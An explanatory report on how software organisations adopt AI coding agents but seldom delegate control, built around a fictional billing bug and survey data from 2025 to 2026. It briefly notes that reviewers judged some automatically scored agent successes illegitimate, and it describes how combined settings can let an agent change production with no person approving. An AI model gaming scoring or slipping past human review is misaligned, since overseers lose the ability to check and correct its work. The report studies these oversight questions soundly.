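# From AI assistants to autonomous agents in software work: why organisations test agents but seldom hand them control

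## What changes when an assistant becomes an agent

Software teams write and change much of their code with AI tools that run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text and code to produce more of it. These tools differ in who acts. An *assistant* suggests code or answers questions, while a person carries out every action. The developer reads the suggestion, decides whether to keep it, runs the program and passes the result to colleagues. An *agent* is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running commands or editing files. Each action it takes through a tool is a *tool call*.

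An agent works in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of available tools, and produces a request, such as a command to run the tests. The software around the model carries out the request and feeds the output back. The model then produces its next request, and so on until the task is finished or someone stops it.

The move from assistants to agents took about four years. GitHub (2021), a service where teams store and review their code, opened a technical preview of Copilot, a code completion tool, on 29 June 2021. As a developer typed, Copilot proposed the next line or a whole function, which the developer could accept or ignore. Chat came next. OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT with a post whose first sample conversation is a request for help with code that does not work. On 22 March 2023 GitHub (2023) announced Copilot Chat, which brought this kind of conversation into the code editor.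 Copilot Chat could explain a block of code, write tests for it or propose a fix for an error, but the developer still had to apply the fix and see whether it worked.

Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic released as a research preview on 24 February 2025, could do that part too. It runs in the terminal, the window where developers type commands. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it can search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and send finished changes to GitHub. Willison (2025) explained that the combination mattered because a tool that can change and run code can test its own work and try again.

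On 19 May 2025 GitHub (2025) followed with a preview of the Copilot coding agent, which works in the background on tasks that a developer assigns to it as they would to a colleague. The agent starts a separate machine in the cloud, copies the code there, makes its changes, runs the tests and opens a *pull request*, a proposed code change that the team reviews before it joins the main code. At the launch GitHub recommended the agent for tasks of low to medium complexity in well-tested code. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) added Agent Merge, which can take a pull request through its checks and merge it into the main code.

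An assistant's suggestions have no effect until a developer acts on them, whereas an agent runs commands that take effect before anyone has read its code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code. Code review, the standard way of guarding software quality, therefore covers only part of what an agent does.

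### From ticket to production

A software change usually starts as a ticket, a written request to fix or add something. A developer edits the code in a branch, a separate copy where changes affect nobody else. Automated tests run the program on cases with known answers. The developer then opens a pull request, and a colleague compares the new code with the old and approves it or asks for changes. Merging puts the change into the main code. The change reaches customers only at deployment, when the company installs the new version in production, the live system they use.

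Many companies automate much of this route with a pipeline, which AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes as a series of stages such as source, build, test and deploy. A company can let the pipeline run all the way to customers or make it stop and wait for a person. It can also limit the damage from a bad release. In a canary deployment, a small share of customers gets the new version first. A feature flag is a switch in the software that, according to AWS's *Implement change*, lets a team turn off a faulty feature without reinstalling anything. If neither is enough, a *rollback* returns the system to its state before the change. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* recommends that the pipeline do this automatically when a release causes trouble.

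Rollback works for code because the old version still exists, but changes to data are harder to reverse. freeCodeCamp's *How to Manage Blue-Green Deployments on AWS ECS with Database Migrations* gives the example of dropping a column, which deletes one field from every record in a database table. Reinstalling the old version of the program does not restore the field, and that version may not run without it. The usual precaution is to add the new field first, move every program over to it, and delete the old field last. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes Amazon's general rule for such cases, which is to avoid "one-way doors", choices that are hard to reverse.

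### A billing bug

Pellworth, a fictional company, sells booking software to hair salons for a monthly fee. A salon complains that it moved to a cheaper plan and still pays the old price. This happens because the invoicing code takes the price from a database column that records what each salon paid when it signed up, while plan changes go into a newer column.

The ticket lists three changes. Someone must update the invoicing code to read the newer column. This repair also needs a newer version of a library (ready-made code from outside the company) that calculates charges for part of a month. The proposed third change is to delete the sign-up column so that no other program can read a wrong price from it.

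Deleting the old column is the dangerous step. Every January, Pellworth gives long-standing customers a discount that depends on their sign-up price, which is stored only in that column. The company keeps backups for 30 days. If the column is deleted in June, nobody will notice until January, when the prices can no longer be restored.

Between the complaint and the finished repair lie a dozen decisions.

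| Decision | Who could make it | Remedy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the ticket and set its priority | Product manager, support lead, or an agent that sorts tickets | Change the priority |
| Choose the repair | Developer or agent | Choose another |
| Edit the invoicing code on a branch | Developer or agent | Discard the branch |
| Run commands on the test copy | Developer or agent | Rebuild the test copy |
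| Adopt the newer library version | Developer, security team or agent | Go back to the old version |
| Judge the tests sufficient and ask for review | Developer or agent | Withdraw the pull request |
| Approve the pull request | A second developer or an AI reviewer | Withdraw approval before the merge |
| Merge | Developer, or an agent once certain conditions hold | Merge a second change that reverses it |
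| Deploy to a few salons | Release engineer, pipeline or agent | Roll back and correct the invoices |
| Extend to all salons | Release engineer, pipeline or agent | Roll back and correct many more invoices |
| Roll back | Engineer on call, an automatic alarm or an agent | Deploy again |
| Delete the sign-up column | Database owner, or any person or agent with sufficient access | None after 30 days |

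In a keynote reported in InfoQ's *QCon London AI Coding State of the Game* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks proposed three variables for deciding how much supervision each piece of AI work needs: how likely the AI is to make a mistake, how much harm the mistake would do, and how easily someone would detect it. A mistake on the branch would do little harm, and the tests would probably catch it. A wrong invoice does some harm, and the salon will complain within the month. A mistake in the deletion would do a lot of harm and be hard to detect, however good the agent is at writing the command.

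### Control, decision by decision

*Delegated control* is an agent's authority to make a consequential change without a person deciding on that particular change. If Pellworth's head of engineering lets an agent merge any library update that passes the tests, the agent has delegated control over merging library updates, because a person has set the rule but doesn't decide on each update. The agent doesn't have delegated control if a developer must read and approve every update before the agent merges it.

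Library updates form an *action class*, a group of actions with similar risk for which a company grants or withholds control as a unit. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class at a time, without counting evidence from one class towards another. A hundred clean library updates would give Pellworth the evidence it needs about library updates, but almost none about deleting columns. Whether to hand over library updates depends on how often the agent errs and what an error costs.

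The word "autonomous" can describe an agent that writes code freely but has no right to deploy it. In *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot cloud agent*, GitHub calls its product an autonomous agent, and it does write code on its own. According to the page as of April 2026, though, the agent could push to only one branch, could not mark its own pull request as ready for review, and could not approve or merge one. The person who had asked for the work could not approve it either, so a second person had to review it. *The Agent That Never Merges* (Hutchison, 2026) describes a smaller case, a pipeline that sorts tickets, plans and builds overnight unattended but leaves every merge to a person.

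An agent's autonomy is also separate from what its tools allow it to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator. It is highly autonomous but can do very little. Another agent may have many powerful tools and stop regularly to ask its user for advice. Most companies would worry more about the second agent, even though it is less autonomous.

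During 2026 several of the decisions in Pellworth's table became settings that a company can switch on separately. A user of Agent Merge chooses whether it repairs failing checks, responds to reviewers' comments or merges the pull request. If told to merge, it does so as soon as GitHub's rules allow, according to GitHub's *Managing issues and pull requests*. Since September an administrator can also let an AI reviewer's approval count towards the number required for a merge. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that this option is off by default and that administrators can limit it to certain file paths, so Pellworth could allow it for the help pages and forbid it for invoicing. PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine-learning library, lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review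 Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

Separate settings can combine to give an agent control that nobody chose to give it. Imagine that Pellworth requires one approval for each change and accepts an AI reviewer's. Another team turns on automatic merging, and the pipeline has for years deployed whatever reaches the main code. An agent can now change production without a person approving the change. A company that wants to know whether it has delegated control therefore has to follow a change along the whole route and check whether a person decides on it at any point.

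### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues made the best-known attempt to grade agents' autonomy more finely. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat this as a choice for the agent's developers, separate from capability, so a very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Their scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

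As an *operator*, Pellworth's developer runs the repair herself. She finds the wrong column, plans the change and uses the agent for small jobs such as completing a line or explaining the library. The agent may offer a suggestion unprompted, but it doesn't act on it until she agrees.

A *collaborator* agent shares the work with the developer. It drafts a plan and she edits it. She might give the agent the library update and keep the invoicing code for herself, because she knows the terms of the salons' contracts. Each can see what the other is doing, and she can take over the agent's part at any time.

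If she is a *consultant*, the agent plans and carries out the repair, and asks her for knowledge it lacks, such as whether a salon that changes plan on the 15th should pay the new price from that day or from the next month. She can pause the agent and ask for changes, but she may not be able to edit its work directly.

The agent contacts an *approver* only when it is stuck, needs a password or has reached an action that requires her consent. She can list such actions in advance, but if she lists merging and deployment and forgets deleting the column, the agent must recognise without help that the deletion is consequential. Feng and colleagues count this among the unsolved problems of this level, along with users who approve requests without really looking at them.

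As an *observer*, she takes no part in the repair. The agent carries the ticket through to production and deletes the column. She can read its log, but her only control is an emergency off-switch, which will be of no use in January.

Scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment, and adopts the five roles for rating agents that companies build for their own use. When the roles are applied to a software change, however, a single role has to describe the whole job. Within one ticket, Pellworth could sensibly make its developer an observer while the agent edits the branch, an approver at the merge and an operator for the deletion. The roles are therefore more useful when a company assigns them to individual decisions. Control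 is then delegated wherever the person only observes a consequential decision, or is an approver but that decision is not on the list of those needing approval. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) goes some way in this direction by building its own five levels from four separate dimensions of authority.

Developers have also had difficulty with the roles. Wu and colleagues included them in a draft questionnaire on coding agents, the final version of which 203 developers answered in August and September 2026. Pilot participants found the options "difficult and time-consuming to interpret". The pilot's think-aloud sessions involved only three people, so this is weak evidence about developers in general, but the names may well be part of the problem. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five roles with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues,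 in which the "consultant" is the AI rather than the user, as in Feng's scale. Wu and colleagues replaced the roles with a five-point scale that runs from close human supervision to independent work by the agent. The new scale is quicker to answer, but a rating of four out of five doesn't show whether the agent may merge code.

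## How far organisations had got: trials in 2025 and the uneven move in 2026

Surveys of companies leave a similar gap, because most count the organisations or developers that use agents and few ask what agents may do without a person's approval. The headline figures for 2025 and 2026 range from 15% to 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions.

### Trials in mid-2025

Between 25 June and 29 July 2025, a few weeks after GitHub opened the preview of its coding agent, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people at all levels of their organisations. Its report, *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), describes an agent as a system that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. Respondents rated how far their organisation had got with agents in each of eleven business functions, including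 software engineering. The options ran from "not at all" through planning, experimenting, piloting and scaling to "fully scaled".

Of these respondents, 23% said their organisation was scaling agents somewhere, and another 39% said it had begun experimenting with them. An organisation counted as scaling if it was expanding its use of agents, even if only within one function. Most of those that were scaling did so in only one or two functions. No more than 10% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, including software engineering.

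Technology companies had gone further. In McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*, 24% of their respondents (about 57 of 237) reported scaling agents in software engineering, the highest share for any combination of industry and function. Roughly three in four still did not report getting beyond a pilot.

Singla and colleagues separately analysed 109 "high performers", respondents who attributed at least 5% of their organisation's earnings to AI and called its value significant. In most functions, these respondents were at least three times as likely as the rest to be scaling agents. They were also more likely to have rules for when a person must check a model's output. A company can evidently use agents widely while people still check their work, so the 23% doesn't measure how many had handed over control.

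Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, came closer to asking about control. In May and June 2025 it surveyed 360 people who lead work on IT applications at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees in North America, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. Three-quarters were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had deployed one. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defines as "goal driven AI tools that do not require human oversight".

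The 15% amounts to 54 people and includes those who were only considering the idea, so it probably overstates how many organisations ran agents with no oversight at all. But Gartner's strict definition also excludes organisations that had handed over one narrow kind of action. A company that lets an agent merge library updates but has someone review the results every week would have to answer no, because it still oversees the agent.

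About 79% of Gartner's respondents expected agents to have a significant or transformative effect on productivity, but they named distrust of vendors and doubts about their own readiness as barriers. Only 19% had high or complete trust in their vendor's protection against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Some 74% saw agents as a new way for attackers to get into the organisation. On governance, 13% strongly agreed that they had the right structures to manage agents, a figure that excludes those who agreed less strongly.

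### Large companies move first

McKinsey repeated its survey between 4 May and 8 June 2026, with 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. The share of organisations scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% among those with annual revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones (McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

Large organisations employed 36% of the respondents, so the combined share for large and smaller companies was roughly 28%, up from 23% a year earlier. That rise was modest given how much the agents improved that year, and almost all of it came from large companies. The share among smaller companies, which would include Pellworth, did not change.

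This time McKinsey also asked about coding agents as a type of tool. About two in ten respondents said their organisation was scaling them, and 31% did at large companies. Chatbots were still far ahead, at 47% of respondents. The coding agent figure isn't directly comparable with the 2025 ceiling of 10%, because the 2025 question covered agents of any kind within the software engineering function, while the new one covered coding agents across the whole organisation. The use of agents in software work may well have grown, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures.

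Nearly a third of respondents (32%) said that their organisation had decided against buying some software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. In 2026, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% credited it with any positive contribution to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as in 2025. The earnings question covers every kind of AI, so the answers can't be used to judge whether coding agents pay for themselves.

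The figures on scaling also don't show who approves the agents' work. A bank that gave a coding agent to 5,000 developers would count as scaling whether it required a second person to approve every pull request or had dropped that requirement.

### What developers report

Individual developers report much more use of agents than their organisations do. Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, received more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries to its 2025 survey. Of those who answered the question "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?", 31% said yes. When Stack Overflow asked 1,100 developers and other professionals the same question in late April 2026, 59% said yes, according to its *Agents on a leash* (2026). Most of the growth was in daily use, which rose from 14% to 37%, while weekly use rose from 9% to 13% and occasional use from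 8% to 9%.

Neither group was a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that people choose to take part in the annual survey, and that Stack Overflow promotes it mainly on its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. Chance alone would normally put a sample of 1,100 off by about three percentage points, far too little to explain a rise of 28 points, but differences in who answered could explain some of it. Later data may not resolve this, because the 2026 annual survey combined AI tools and AI agents in its main question on AI use and stopped asking whether respondents were professional developers.

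JetBrains, which makes programming tools and sells its own coding agents, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. The comparable weekly figure from Stack Overflow's April survey was much lower, at 50%.

Part of the gap comes from who took part, since Stack Overflow's respondents included students, executives and academic researchers. But even among its full-stack developers, who build both the visible part of a program and the part behind it, the weekly figure was 51%. A few weeks' difference in timing could matter a little, because use was growing fast. JetBrains found that 18% of developers used Claude Code at work in January and 39% by the summer. The wording probably matters more, because JetBrains counted coding agents "in one form or another",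 and a developer who has one inside her code editor may not think of it as an "AI agent" when a survey uses that term. JetBrains also set quotas by region and weighted the answers for several factors, including familiarity with its own products. That reduces the influence of its customers, but it can't correct for developers who answered because AI interests them.

Use also varied between industries. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 55% of respondents in financial technology used agents daily, compared with 44% in software development, 31% in banking and 17% in energy. The survey's 1,100 respondents were spread over more than a dozen industries, so each figure comes from a small group and only the wide gaps deserve much weight.

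By the April survey, developers were using agents much more and worrying about them somewhat less. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% to 47% within a year, and for security it fell from 56% to 44%. Even so, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on autopilot.

These two answers are a better guide to control than any figure on use, but they describe the habits of individuals. A "system change" could be a new package on a developer's laptop or an altered table in the production database. People can also run agents on autopilot without delegating control. The owner of Hutchison's overnight pipeline could truthfully report using autopilot every night without having handed over any merges. Conversely, a developer who approves each command on her own machine may work for a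 company whose pipeline deploys an agent's change with no further check.

### Production changes without a reviewer

In the summer of 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat asked companies whether they let certain changes go into production on the results of automated evaluations alone, with no human review, or were building their systems to permit this within a year. An automated evaluation is a set of tests that a program runs and scores. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that among organisations deploying autonomous agents, the share that allowed such changes or was building towards them fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

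The August survey had 140 respondents, and about 118 of them worked for organisations that deploy agents.

| Position in August 2026 | All 140 respondents | Respondents at organisations that deploy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Allows unreviewed production changes for some low-risk agents or changes | 27% | 32% |
| Is building towards this within 12 months | 20% | 24% |
| Expects to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 35% | 42% |
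| Deploys no autonomous agents | 16% | n/a |
| Unsure | 2% | 2% |

It is doubtful that companies changed their minds between July and August. Each survey drew on a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members, so the results do not compare the same companies. The share of respondents with the final say on buying AI also rose, from 44% in July to 53% in August. Plumb points out that the fall also appears among these decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%, and concludes that the change in the mix of respondents does not explain it.

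That deals with one difference between the groups, but they may also have differed in industry, company size or experience with agents. In the same survey, the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, which suggests that they did. Companies seldom adopt a tool that quickly, so it seems more likely that the August survey reached different companies. If so, that probably also explains some of the fall in unreviewed changes. Spending plans barely changed, which also suggests this. In July, 31% of respondents named human review as the area where their investment in reliability would grow most, compared with 30% in August.

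July may also have been an unusually high starting point. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), which covers the June round of 157 enterprises, puts the share allowing or building towards unreviewed deployment at two-thirds. If that figure counts only organisations with agents, the shares for June, July and August are 67%, 75% and 56%, and the drop from June to August is about 11 points, rather than the 19 points from July. If it counts every respondent, the matching August figure is 47% and the drop from June is about 20 points. In June, only one enterprise in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that this share had nearly tripled by July, even though the proportion of organisations whose agents passed their tests and then failed customers had not changed. Swings of this size within weeks would be expected when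 the respondents are small groups of volunteers that change every month.

Reported failure rates were high in every survey round. In June, half of the enterprises had shipped an agent that passed internal evaluations and then failed a customer. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment reported at least one such failure, by an agent or another AI feature, in the previous twelve months. These failures may have made companies more cautious, but the surveys don't establish a cause. Plumb rules out one possible cause, the public call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for AI development to slow down, because he made it in September, after the August survey.

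The August figures are more useful as a snapshot than as the end of a trend. About a third of the organisations with agents already let some changes through without review, and a somewhat larger group did not intend to. With 118 respondents, chance alone could move either figure by eight or nine percentage points. The bias from self-selection is harder to measure. People who read a site about AI in business and volunteer for a survey on agent reliability probably work for companies that are ahead of most others, so the share that allows unreviewed changes is likely to be lower among companies in general.

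### One company, four answers

The surveys' results are more consistent than they seem. Suppose that by August 2026 all of Pellworth's developers use a coding agent every day, and the company is extending it from the invoicing team to the others. One agent may merge any library update that passes the tests, and the pipeline then deploys it. A developer looks through the week's updates on Fridays. Every other change needs a second person's approval before merging.

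| What the survey measures | Published result | Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly use of coding agents at work (JetBrains, 2026) | 90% of professional developers | Yes, every developer |
| Scaling agents in at least one function (McKinsey, 2026) | 22% of smaller organisations | Yes |
| Considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight (Gartner, 2025) | 15% of IT application leaders | No, because of the Friday check |
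| Letting some production changes through on automated evaluation alone (Plumb, 2026) | 32% of respondents at organisations with agents | Yes, for library updates |

Use describes what people do, and it can be widespread in a company without any decision by management. Scaling describes how far a tool has spread. Delegated control is permission for an agent to act, and it need not grow with use or scaling. If Pellworth withdrew its agent's right to merge library updates tomorrow, its answers to the JetBrains and McKinsey surveys would stay the same. A company that lets a single agent restart a production server at night has delegated control, but McKinsey would not count it as scaling.

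The results also have different bases. JetBrains' 90% is a share of developers, so a company with fifty developers can be counted fifty times. VentureBeat's 32% excludes organisations without agents, and the share of all respondents is 27%.

VentureBeat's question comes closest to measuring control because it concerns whether a person decides on a consequential step. The 32% figure is more suitable than the better-known 56%, which also includes companies that were only building towards unreviewed changes. The 56% can therefore fall when a company drops a plan, even if no agent loses a permission it already had.

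Even the 32% is a rough measure. *The agent evaluation gap* refers to deploying "agent changes", which could mean changes that agents make or new versions of the agents. Plumb takes it to mean the first, but some respondents may have understood it as the second. The question also doesn't separate minor permissions from consequential ones. A company that lets an agent correct spelling on its help pages gives the same answer as one that lets an agent change how it calculates invoices.

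Respondents can also report only the permissions they know about. If an agent gained control through a combination of settings that nobody planned, a manager may sincerely say that a person approves everything. The company's records would be more reliable. For each class of action, they could show how many of last month's changes reached production without a person deciding on them.

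## Why trials did not turn into handovers

Before a company hands a decision to an agent, it has to believe that the agent will usually be right, that the time saved is worth the risk, and that someone could notice and stop a bad action. Companies may have lacked one or more of these beliefs in 2025. They may also have been too cautious and withheld decisions that agents could have handled. These problems need different remedies, since a better model makes fewer mistakes but doesn't help a company that can't tell what its agents did.

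### Small errors over many steps

To repair Pellworth's invoicing code, an agent might make 50 tool calls, such as searching for the price column, editing a file and running the tests. If each call has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With a 99.9% chance per call, it is about 95%.

| Success rate per step | All of 10 steps succeed | All of 50 steps succeed | All of 200 steps succeed |
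|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Coding agents do repair many of their mistakes by running the tests and reading the error messages. If an agent catches and fixes nine in ten mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step effectively falls to 0.1%, and the chance of a correct result rises from 61% to 95%. Good tests can therefore help as much as a model that makes a tenth as many errors. But they can't catch mistakes they don't cover, and nobody at Pellworth has written a test for the January discount.

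The steps are also not independent. An agent that misreads a ticket will carry the error into every later step, but it may complete another task without trouble. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that failures clustered by task when it ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a mediocre average may therefore be dependable at one kind of work, which is a reason to judge each action class separately. But METR normally runs each task only six times, which is too few to establish that an agent is dependable. An agent with a true success rate of 61% would succeed in all six runs about 5% of the time.

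### What a 50% time horizon leaves out

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though it usually finishes them much faster.

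A developer who tries an agent on a branch can accept a 50% success rate, because she can discard the failures and lose only the time it takes to identify them. An agent that deployed its own changes would put the failures into production too. Agents reach higher success rates only on much shorter tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results, reports that GPT-5 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks that take them 25 minutes, so one in five of even the shorter tasks fails.

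METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending METR's existing curve would put the 99% horizon at about 44 seconds. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's summary of the best public models in early 2026 as a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, an eighth as long. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so the log odds of success fall in a straight line against that logarithm. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50%, 4 to 1 at 80% and 99 to 1 at 99%, so the distance from 50% to 99% is ln 99 / ln 4, or about 3.3, times the distance from 50% to 80%. The 12-hour task must therefore shrink by a factor of 8 to the power 3.3, or nearly a thousand.

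The 44-second figure is too unreliable to plan around. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. The straight line used in the calculation therefore fails within the range it covers. Still, a company can learn very little from a 12-hour horizon about which work an agent would get right 99 times in 100.

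The horizons have grown very fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Metavert found that the 80% horizon of earlier models was four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, and the week is a 50% figure as METR's headline numbers usually are, the best models now complete tasks of four to ten hours about 80% of the time.

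Figures for such long tasks are uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the number of long ones rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. We can be more confident that agents are improving quickly than that any one of them can do a week's work.

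METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained, with a clear goal and a result that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when scored on the work as a whole. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the automatically scored successes illegitimate.

METR times professionals who have little or no background on each task, so its time horizon compares an agent with a new freelancer. A freelancer given Pellworth's billing ticket might well follow every instruction in it, including the one to delete the sign-up column. The mistake is in the ticket, so an agent could carry out every step correctly and still destroy the prices.

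### Gains from using agents, and gains from handing over

In mid-2025 a company also had little evidence that agents were worth the trouble. Early that year, METR had run a trial with experienced developers working in code they knew well. AI tools slowed them down even though they felt more productive (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*). The 16 developers took 19% longer (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*). The trial was small and the tools are long out of date, so it doesn't show how agents affect developers now, but it is a reason to be wary of surveys in which people rate their own productivity.

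In METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, and running time is unusually easy to measure, but the result suggests that people with a current model do some work much faster than people with one from early 2026.

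Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied ordinary software work on a much larger scale, using records for tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. In early 2026, the company offered its staff two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The main estimate covers engineers who had used either agent in the week of 5 January. The researchers used the records of colleagues who never used either agent to estimate how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents. By the end of April, the engineers had merged 24% more than that (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

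The result passed some sensible checks. When the researchers pretended that the agents had arrived in October 2025, they found no effect (a change of -1.1%). The gain also lasted, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier study of the AI code editor Cursor, He and colleagues had found a gain that vanished by the third month. In a second analysis, Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five days or more. This is weaker evidence that agents caused the increase, because engineers may use them most in weeks when the work suits them.

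Engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the checks missed. Counting merged pull requests also favours small changes and ignores quality. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and they found about twice the gain for Copilot CLI (25%) as for Claude Code (11%). They call this surprising, because public comparisons generally favoured Claude Code, and suggest that engineers used the two for different work or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's way of working better. A gain of around a quarter seems believable for Microsoft, but the researchers leave open whether it justifies the cost, which can run to millions of dollars a year.

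All of these studies measured what people gain by using AI. A company considering delegating control needs to know what it would gain by removing a person's decision, which can be much less. Suppose Pellworth's agent prepares 20 library updates a week and a developer spends ten minutes approving each. Letting the agent merge them would save at most three hours and twenty minutes a week, minus the time for the Friday check. One bad release could cancel out months of that saved time. Pellworth already has the larger benefit of not having to prepare the updates by hand. Handing over approval would become more worthwhile if agents produced so many changes that approving them became the slowest part of the work.

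### Missing controls, and who sells them

Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, surveyed 919 senior leaders about agents of all kinds. According to ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage*, about half of their projects had got no further than a proof of concept. Respondents cited security, privacy or compliance (52%) and the technical difficulty of managing agents at scale (51%) as barriers to full implementation. People still verified seven in ten of agents' decisions. Dynatrace's chief technology strategist, Alois Reitbauer, argued that companies were held back by a lack of confidence that agents would behave as intended, not by doubts about AI's value. He recommended real-time visibility into what agents do, which is close to what Dynatrace sells.

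Forrester, a research and advisory company, reached a similar diagnosis in 2026. Three-quarters of the leaders it surveyed said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority used them in operations for anything beyond chatbots with a few added abilities. In ITPro's *Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it*, Forrester blames missing orchestration (the software that coordinates agents and their access to shared data), weak control and the lack of a separate identity for each agent. It also describes a "trust tax", the cost of logging every action and being able to defend it to an auditor. One large difference is that Forrester also blames uncertain returns. It argues that most companies can't justify going beyond a pilot for narrow efficiency gains, which is hard to reconcile with Reitbauer's claim.

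Three-quarters of Dynatrace's respondents expected their AI budget to grow, but that doesn't settle the dispute in Reitbauer's favour, because a company can spend more on pilots to find out whether agents are worth the money. Each account could also be right about different companies. A bank may see a clear benefit but have no way to satisfy its auditor, while Pellworth has no such auditor but saves only three hours a week.

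In 2025, 38% of the organisations Deloitte surveyed were piloting agents, 14% had something ready to deploy and 11% were using agents in production. Deloitte attributes the gap between pilots and production to old computer systems, poorly organised data and unsuitable governance. It recommends that companies redesign their operations, a service that consultancies like Deloitte sell. It also warns that vendors have relabelled ordinary automation as agents, so some of the stalled pilots may never have needed an agent.

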